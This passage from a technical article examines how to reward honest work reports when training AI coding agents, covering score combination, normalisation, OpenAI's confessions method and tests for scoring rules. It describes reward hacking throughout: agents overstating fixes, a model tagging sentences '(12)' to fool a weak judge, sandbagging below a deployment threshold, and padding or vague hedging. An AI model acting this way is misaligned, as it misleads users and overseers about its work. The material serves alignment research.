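| Failure, overstated report | 0 (−0.50) | 0.22 (−0.71) | 0.435 (−0.42) |

### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying the report score by the task reward gives every failed attempt 0, whatever its report says. An honest report of a failure therefore gets the same reward as a dishonest one, even though users most need honesty when the task has failed. If all four attempts in a group fail, the group provides no training signal.

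*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes the same problem in training a model to find mistakes in agents' runs. The reward multiplied a score for leaving correct steps alone by a score for catching real mistakes. On a failed run, the product was 0 unless the model caught at least one mistake, so some groups gave the model nothing to learn from. The fix was a separate term for correctly judging whether the run had failed, weighted 0.3 against 0.7 for the product.

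Partial credit for the task also helps. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to recover from errors, gives up to 0.3 for an unfinished task, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Without that credit, every attempt at the same task would have received the same reward for 38% of the training tasks. In the constructed example, the agent fixed two of three bugs, so a similar rule might give 0.2 for the work. Multiplying that by the report scores gives 0.2 for the honest report of failure and 0.087 for the overstated one. But an agent that fixed nothing would still receive zero reward, even if it reported that honestly.

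Multiplication does have one real advantage, which is that an agent can't earn anything by giving up and saying so.

### Adding them

Adding the report score to the task reward ranks the honest failure above the overstated one, and still separates them when every attempt fails. But the honest failure scores 0.43 below the group's mean, so the update makes that whole attempt less likely, including the sentence that admits the failure. Raising it to the mean would require a weight of about 3.5 on the report score, and the report would then count for much more than the work.

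The harm is smaller than it looks, because the agent has to write some report after failing. Training discourages the overstated report more than the honest one, so over many groups the honest report becomes relatively more likely. The average push toward honesty depends on the gap between the two rewards, here 0.28, because the group's mean cancels out. But the signal is noisy. The only failure in a group may have an honest report, and that update then pushes against honesty with nothing to offset it.

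Adding the scores also lets an agent earn each part of the reward independently of the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained on a weighted sum of accuracy and four measures of good behaviour, such as avoiding redundant steps. Around step 1,302, the behaviour scores and the total reward were still rising while accuracy was falling. An agent could easily come to rely on a report score in the same way, since describing unfinished work accurately is usually easier than finishing it.

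### Training the report on its own score

When only the reports are scored, the honest failure gets +0.14, the same as the two successes, and the overstated one gets −0.42. To keep these values from affecting how the agent learns to do the task, training can apply the report score only to the report's words and the task reward only to the work before them.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems. The models wrote a solution, then an analysis ending in a stated confidence. The reward for the solution depended on whether it was correct, and the reward for the analysis depended on the Brier score of the stated confidence.

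They also compared each analysis only with analyses of solutions that had the same outcome, correct or incorrect, instead of with the mean of the whole group. In the example, the two failures would then be compared only with each other, so the honest one would get +0.28 and the overstated one −0.28.

This matters because a failed task often leaves more to report. If the honest report of a failure missed a detail and scored 0.8, it would fall just below the mean of all four reports, and training would discourage it slightly. If it were compared only with the report of the other failure, it would get +0.18.

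The table shows results for the smallest of their models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | 68.7% | 0.059 |
| Separate rewards, whole-group comparison | 66.4% | 0.069 |
| Separate rewards, same-outcome comparison | 67.9% | 0.030 |

Separating the rewards helped here only when the comparison changed too. With a larger model, the combined reward did about as well as separate rewards on the same test and had lower calibration error on harder competition problems (0.092 against 0.126). So a well-chosen sum can match separate rewards, at least for stating confidence.

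The same-outcome comparison also needs several successful and several failed attempts at each problem. If only one attempt in a group fails, its report can't be compared with any other and gets an advantage of zero. Pavlenko and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem, which would take a lot of compute for long agent tasks. The method also needs a clear boundary between the work and the report. A final message provides one, but the boundary is less clear if the agent also makes claims in its commit messages.

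### OpenAI's confessions

The best-known use of a separate honesty reward is the confessions method that OpenAI published in December 2025. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession with three parts:

1. a list of the instructions and objectives, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
2. an analysis of whether it met each one
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

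A reward model scores the list for completeness, the analysis for accuracy and the last part for coverage. Omitting an objective from the list or falsely claiming to have met one lowers the score. The reward model has no labels showing what the reporting model actually did.

In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, four of the researchers (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. They argue that an honest admission is easier to write and verify than a convincing lie, and they don't assume that the confession judge is impossible to fool. If a lie gets past the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

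This argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. A judge may rarely notice it, and may also reject a true account of it because the judge doesn't understand the explanation. If the judge rejects true accounts more often than it catches lies, the condition for disclosure fails and the agent gets more reward by staying silent.

The experiments support the argument when the cheating is obvious. In one test, the team deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge caught fewer failures as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted to nearly all of its failures.

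Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the chance of missing a given violation is higher. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved in 11 of 12 evaluations. The summary also gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination:

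| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

(The four figures add up to only 95.3%.) The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. OpenAI describes most confession errors as benign confusion. But in a work report, false confessions would send readers looking for failures that never happened.

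In a later analysis of a somewhat improved version, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model much more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, and changed little when it had behaved well. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, where confessions seemed to get worse. In that test, the model had read that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the confessions that appeared to miss the sandbagging, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay under the limit.

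OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with relatively small-scale training. Confessions reveal misbehaviour only after it has happened. They mostly miss failures that the model didn't recognise as failures, and Barak and colleagues add that a model may not confess to things nobody thought to ask about.

### Why a confession is not a work report

Confessions are mainly useful for monitoring. A model could tell the user that all three bugs are fixed, then admit in the confession that one isn't. The confession would help a developer monitoring the model, but the user would still believe the false report unless someone passed the confession on.

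For a work report, the honesty reward has to apply to the text the user reads. The task grader must then ignore that text and use only the tests, the files and the final state of the system. Otherwise, admitting a failure could lower the reward again.

Penalising a report for omitting a failure that the agent later confesses to would lower the agent's reward because of its confession, which OpenAI's method rules out. The agent would then have a reason to leave the failure out of both the report and the confession.

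Just asking for a second account may not achieve much. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a model that was prompted, without special training, to give a structured self-report alongside its answer. The report tended to match the prose. The model wrote both in one go, so it isn't clear whether training or a separate request would make the second account more useful.

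Even when the task and the report have separate rewards, each reward can affect both, because the same model weights produce the work and the report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that honesty training of this kind could in theory make a model worse at its main task. It instead trains honesty into a small set of added weights that stay off while the main model works. An agent could switch such weights on just before writing its final report.

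### When a bonus reaches the cap

If a designer adds rewards together, the weights in the formula may differ from the weights that training applies. For example, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* trained early versions of a customer-support agent on F1, and they almost stopped consulting the company's documents. The paper therefore added a bonus of 0.2 × precision × the share of the relevant document sections that the agent had retrieved, and capped the total reward at 1.

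| Weight of the bonus | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% |
| 0.2 | 26.7% |
| 0.4 | 30.7% |

Doubling the bonus undid most of the improvement. The team suggests that the agent may have reached the cap too early. If the agent retrieves every relevant section and its precision and coverage are equal, the total reaches 1 when both are 0.83 with a weight of 0.2. With a weight of 0.4, it reaches 1 when both are 0.71, and beyond that point the agent gains nothing by removing its remaining false claims. Even the smaller bonus had a drawback, since the share of conversations that the agent answered in text fell from 81.2% to 70.0%.

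The same could happen to a coding agent that earns a bonus for running tests. A designer can avoid this by leaving room under the cap for a perfect report score plus the full bonus.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Because standard group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a trivial flaw in a report can be penalized as heavily as a serious one. Suppose all four attempts succeed, three reports score 1, and the fourth scores 0.98 because of a wrong line count. The first three get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. If the fourth report had instead falsely announced a fix and scored 0.435, the four advantages would not change.

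In a group that mixes successes and failures, the task reward accounts for most of the spread, so differences between reports have less effect on the advantage. In the original example, the standard deviation is 0.58, so the reward gap of 0.28 between the honest and the overstated failure becomes an advantage gap of 0.49. If those two attempts formed their own group, the advantage gap would be 2. The report score has a nominal weight of 0.5 in both groups, but its effect is about four times as large in the group of two.

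Stoianov and colleagues left out the division when they trained the customer-support agent, but this can leave a minor reward too weak to learn from. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model used the correct format 76.3% of the time with the division and 0% without it, although its accuracy was almost the same. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the narrower range of the format reward may have contributed. A report score worth at most 0.5 could have the same problem when combined with a task reward that has a much wider range.

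Their own method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. Correct formatting rose to 80.7%, and accuracy rose as well. Before the final rescaling, the four attempts would get:

| Attempt | Divided after adding | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Success, accurate report | +0.98 | +1.29 |
| Failure, accurate report | −0.74 | −0.71 |
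| Failure, overstated report | −1.23 | −1.87 |

The gap between the two failures more than doubles, but the honest failure remains well below zero. Separate normalisation also magnifies the effect of a wrong line count just as much as before, and now does so in mixed groups too. Rounding report scores to the nearest tenth would remove many of these trivial differences, but also a few real ones.

Changing the weights may not help much either. In maths experiments that rewarded answers for being correct and for being short, Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on length barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, because length was the easier goal and the model met it anyway. Only cutting the weight to a quarter made a clear difference.

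A more effective remedy was to give the length reward only when the answer was correct. Giving the report score only when the task succeeds would be a serious mistake, because this is another form of multiplying the score by the task reward, and an honest report of a failed task would again get no reward.

### Could an agent gain by attempting less?

An agent rewarded only for the accuracy of its report could earn the full reward by doing very little, since it would have little to misreport. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a run that leaves files unread doesn't count as misleading if the agent says so. That is the right way to measure honesty, but if it were the only basis for the reward, the agent could read one file and admit that it had skipped the others. Including skipped work in the list of facts to report doesn't prevent this, since the agent can state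 every item on the list.

The task reward has to make the attempt worthwhile. Let s be the chance of success, w the weight on the report score, r the expected report score after a real attempt, and r₀ the score for doing nothing and admitting it. If the rewards are added, attempting the task pays when

s > w × (r₀ − r)

With w = 0.5, r₀ = 1 and r = 0.8, the agent should attempt anything with more than a 10% chance of success. If w were 3.5, the weight that lifted the honest failure to the group's mean, the threshold would be 70%.

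The threshold can never exceed w when report scores stay between 0 and 1, but it can if the score has no lower limit. A rule that subtracts 9 for each false claim, for example, could make any complicated task too risky to attempt.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* addresses a similar worry about stated confidence. A model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Because the Brier score's penalty is bounded, this strategy doesn't maximize the combined reward for correctness and calibration. If a model has probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, the combined reward averages p², so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more on average.

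A logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalty has no limit. In that case the average reward is

p + p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, this average is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. When Pavlenko and colleagues put a logarithmic score into a single combined reward, their models often ended up stating extremely low confidence and refusing to answer. When they used the same score to train only the confidence text, the 7B base model reached 76.7% accuracy on the main test, though it needed longer training.

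As another safeguard, the customer-support agent earned less for handing a conversation to a human if another attempt in the same group had produced a higher-scoring reply. A coding agent could earn less task reward for stopping early when another attempt finished the job. This reduction should apply only to the task reward, because lowering the report score too would penalise the agent for admitting that it had stopped.

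If the report score applies only to the words of the report, it gives the agent no direct incentive to attempt less, because it doesn't affect the agent's earlier actions. If the designer also wants the score to encourage the agent to run checks it would otherwise skip, the score has to apply to those earlier actions too. It then needs a bounded range and a low weight to keep the agent from doing less work.

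## How can a scoring rule be tested before and after training?

Many of the weaknesses described so far can be found before any training. A designer can make one small edit that plainly improves or worsens a report, then check whether the score rises or falls to match. The first two tables below apply this test to the constructed example by arithmetic. The later experiments used financial research reports, biographies, customer support and other writing, so they apply to work reports only by analogy.

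### Five edits

1. Replace a falsehood with a true admission. In OVERSTATED, "fixed C" becomes "C is not fixed". The score should rise.
2. Delete a reported failure. FAITHFUL loses its statement that four tests fail. The score should fall.
3. Add a filler claim. OVERSTATED gains "I opened the settings file". The score should not rise.
4. Split a claim in two. In OVERSTATED, "fixed A" becomes "I changed the code that caused bug A" and "bug A no longer occurs". The score should not change.
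5. Replace a falsehood with an uncheckable statement. In OVERSTATED, "fixed C" becomes "my changes substantially address the issues behind C". The score should gain less than it does from the true admission.

The result of a test can depend on the starting report. Plain precision passes the filler test on FAITHFUL, whose score stays at 1, but fails it on OVERSTATED, whose score rises from 0.75 to 0.78. The deletion test needs a control because some rules lower the score when a report loses any true claim. Deleting the mention of a failure should lower the score more than deleting an ordinary detail.

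Here are the scores of the four original reports under each of the main rules, with the same settings as before.

| Rule | FAITHFUL | OVERSTATED | TERSE | PADDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (k = 4, u = 0) | 8 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Conflict-only | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Precision with a gate of 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Smoothed precision | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
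| Smoothed precision plus bonus | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Smoothed precision, filler removed | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| F1@8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Capped count, minus 0.5 per false claim | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Checklist reward | 1.00 | 0.58 | undefined | 0.58 |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.56 |
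| F1 with stricter precision | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Precision-led product | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Precision minus omission penalty | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Weighted precision | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Weighted precision and coverage | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| The same with a gate of 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| The same with strict priority | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.46 |
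| Score on a fixed list | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Thirteen of the 21 rules put FAITHFUL alone in first place, so ranking these reports correctly is not a demanding test. The edit tests are harder to pass. "Partly" means that deleting the claim that reports the failure lowers the score, but no more than deleting any other true claim does.

| Rule | Admission | Deletion | Filler | Splitting | Uncheckable |
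|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-only | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Precision, gated precision, weighted precision | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Sum, smoothed precision with or without bonus, F1@8, capped count | Pass | Partly | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| All-or-nothing | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| F1 of precision and coverage, precision-led product, omission penalty, weighted precision and coverage with or without gate or priority | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
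| Smoothed precision with filler removed, F1 with stricter precision | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Coverage, checklist reward, score on a fixed list | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The three rules that pass everything compare the report with a list that exists before the scorer reads the report. But one of them is coverage alone, which lets an agent invent any number of facts without penalty. The five edits don't reveal this flaw because none of them adds a new falsehood. If FAITHFUL also included the false claim that the agent had backed up the database, all three rules would still give it full marks.

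A designer should therefore add a sixth edit that inserts a false claim about something outside the list. The fixed-list score could pass this test if it subtracted a set amount for each such claim. Splitting a false claim in two would then double the penalty, which fails the fourth test, but an agent has no reason to split its false claims.

The size of a score change matters as well as its direction. Under the sum, replacing "fixed C" with the vague statement raises the score by 4 points, while replacing it with the truth raises it by 5. If the false, vague and truthful versions of OVERSTATED formed one group, their advantages would be −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93, so training would reinforce the vague version as well as the truthful one. Under the fixed-list score, the advantages would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so training would reinforce only the truthful version.

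### Running the edits through a real checker

This arithmetic assumes that every verdict is correct. Because the checker can make mistakes, the designer has to score the edited reports with the same checker that training will use. The designer should first score some unedited reports twice to see how much the score varies when the report hasn't changed.

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made edits of this kind to 30 financial research reports written by AI agents. Their scorer groups yes-or-no checks under analytical questions and gives each question a completeness score from 0 to 1. Deleting the passages that answered a question lowered its average score from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge model and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text moved by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the team rescored unchanged reports. However,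 the score did not fall for 7 of the 27 questions they analysed with one judge, and for 5 with the other.

They also lengthened reports by 40% with irrelevant text, or duplicated paragraphs, and detected no gain in score. With 30 reports, though, they could rule out only gains above about 3 points out of 100. Rescoring unchanged reports with one judge had shifted the average by 2.5 points. They didn't test empty elaboration on the right topic, which is closer to the filler in a work report.

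The edited answers from Wanner and colleagues can be used to test how a scoring rule handles deleted and falsified facts, though they aren't about agents' work. Adding a closing sentence such as "all requirements are met" is also worth trying. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against a list of criteria increasingly declared that its answers met them, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give high scores.

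### Holding the work fixed

Yang and colleagues propose testing a rule on whole reports by comparing an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report on the same work. All three should get the same task credit but different report scores. The over-hedged report tests whether the rule favours omission. They have not run the comparison.

In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but at one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting import. A faithful report would keep the claim for the other six and flag the button as unfinished. An over-hedged report would withdraw the whole claim, which avoids the error but hides the six tooltips the agent did add.

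Suppose each location counts as one fact, and the over-hedged report says only that the agent worked on tooltips. Plain precision gives the faithful and over-hedged reports the same score of 1, and the overstated report 0.86. The fixed-list score gives the faithful report 1, the overstated one 0.71 and the over-hedged one 0. Yang and colleagues don't specify which of the two bad reports should rank lower.

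Hedging can also take the form of sentences like "Bug A may be fixed" and "some tests may fail", which none of the four example reports includes. Both are technically true, and a lenient checker might mark them as supported and credit them as coverage. A report made entirely of such sentences could then tie with FAITHFUL, so the scorer should give a hedge full credit only when the records are unclear.

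Requiring equal task credit also tests the task grader. If the overstated report earns more task credit than the faithful one, the grader is responding to the report's wording, because nothing else differs.

### Scoring trained models with other rewards

After training, a higher score under the training reward doesn't show that reports have improved. One easy check is to score the same outputs with other rules.

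Amatya and colleagues reproduced five training methods, then used all five rewards to score answers from the untrained model and four of the trained ones. They left out the fifth trained model because its one-word answers made scores per word meaningless. Only two of the four trained models scored highest on the reward they were trained with, and one of those did so only because every other model's answers failed that reward's format check.

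Another method, FLAME, trains on pairs of answers ranked by precision, yet its own reward scored the trained model's answers lower than the untrained model's. Two other methods' rewards scored the trained model's answers higher, although none of the benchmarks did. Each method had only one short training run, so the results are weak evidence of which method is best. But they show that rewards meant to measure factuality can rank the same answers differently.

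For work reports, a designer could score each saved version of the agent with several rules from the tables above. If the training score hasn't risen, training has probably failed or the format has changed. If the score has risen but coverage or the share of failures disclosed has fallen, the agent has probably learned to exploit the rule.

### When a better offline score means a less useful agent

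Even an evaluation that agrees with human judges can favour the wrong model. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* compared its final customer-support model with a variant trained partly to match templates of operators' answers. A judge model compared each pair of answers, in both orders, on how well they fitted the templates. Excluding ties, the variant won 74.2% of the comparisons. The judge had agreed reasonably well with human majority votes on 1,500 pairs (a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

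But in the first trial with real customers, the variant closed fewer conversations without a human operator than the final model did (78.6% against 84.4%). It also reduced operators' time per customer by less (11.0% against 28.6%). The offline hallucination rate had correctly predicted which model would do better, at 23.5% for the variant and 8.6% for the final model. The judge seems to have measured style well enough, but style poorly predicted whether customers would still need a human operator.

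A coding agent's equivalent might be how often users challenge its reports and how much work follows. In the disputed cases that Yang and colleagues traced, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A fall in challenges would be encouraging, but it could also mean that false reports had become more convincing. Someone should therefore audit a random sample of unchallenged reports.

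### Changing the judge

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* also tested whether its result depended on the choice of judge. Four judge models, given the same prompt and inputs, scored the final model and the version trained to imitate GPT-5.5. The table shows the hallucination rate each judge found.

| Model scored | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
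| Imitation model | 4.5% | 5.2% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Final model | 1.5% | 1.7% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

Every judge ranked the final model first, but the judges' absolute rates differed by a factor of about six. A target such as "fewer than 5% of reports contain a false claim" therefore means little unless it specifies which judge is used.

Judges can agree fairly easily when they rank only two models. *RubricAtlas* provides a harder test, with two judges ranking ten agents. One judge's scores were 8 points lower on average, but the rankings were similar. Of the 36 pairs of agents that one judge separated by more than a point, the other reversed one. The judges agreed far more on specific checks (kappa 0.71) than on general rules about flawed arguments (median kappa 0.16), which left them to decide what counted as "overstated". The two kinds of check differed in other ways too, but it still seems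 wise to ask a checker whether the log shows a full test run rather than whether a report exaggerates.

### What to track during training

Four measurements would reveal most of the problems above:

- Claims per report. A steady rise suggests padding, and a sharp fall suggests that the agent is learning to say little.
- The share of claims that are unverifiable. If it rises as contradicted claims fall, the agent may be replacing falsehoods with vague statements.
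- The share of recorded failures that reports disclose. Counting admissions alone would be misleading, because a better agent has fewer failures to admit.
- The score from a checker that training doesn't use.

The published KnowRL model shows why a test should report counts as well as accuracy. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 short questions and found that the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two, even though reported accuracy had risen from 2.00% to 5.71%. Accuracy rose because it excludes questions the model declined, and the share it declined had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%. The reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) would otherwise encourage the opposite behavior, with a model producing many claims, including doubtful ones, so the paper subtracts a small fixed penalty for every claim.

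Vague wording can also increase without affecting the main score much. When *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, removed its penalty for ambiguity, hedging phrases rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per hundred words.

To measure disclosure, the designer can plant failures in some tasks, such as a broken tool, so that the right answer doesn't depend on the scorer's list. The number of tests the agent runs is also worth recording, since an agent can have fewer recorded failures because it stopped looking for them.

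*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family as the outside checker. Every 20 training steps, this judge and the training judge grade the same responses to tasks unlike those used in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is learning to score well with the training judge rather than to write better responses. A judge that is always too harsh or too lenient can't cause this, because its bias shifts its whole score curve up or down. The paper also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects.

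That share can grow quickly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in reinforcement learning, describes a medical experiment with a weak judge. Of the criteria the model newly gained credit for, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. Training with a strong judge did not show this rise, but judges working without the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

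*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that a better checker can't compensate for criteria that leave out important kinds of failure. The outside checker should therefore sometimes work without the list of reportable facts. It should read the records and two reports, then choose the report that would leave the user better informed. People should also read some of the reports, because *Checking the Checkers* describes models whose outputs fooled both the training judge and the outside judge.
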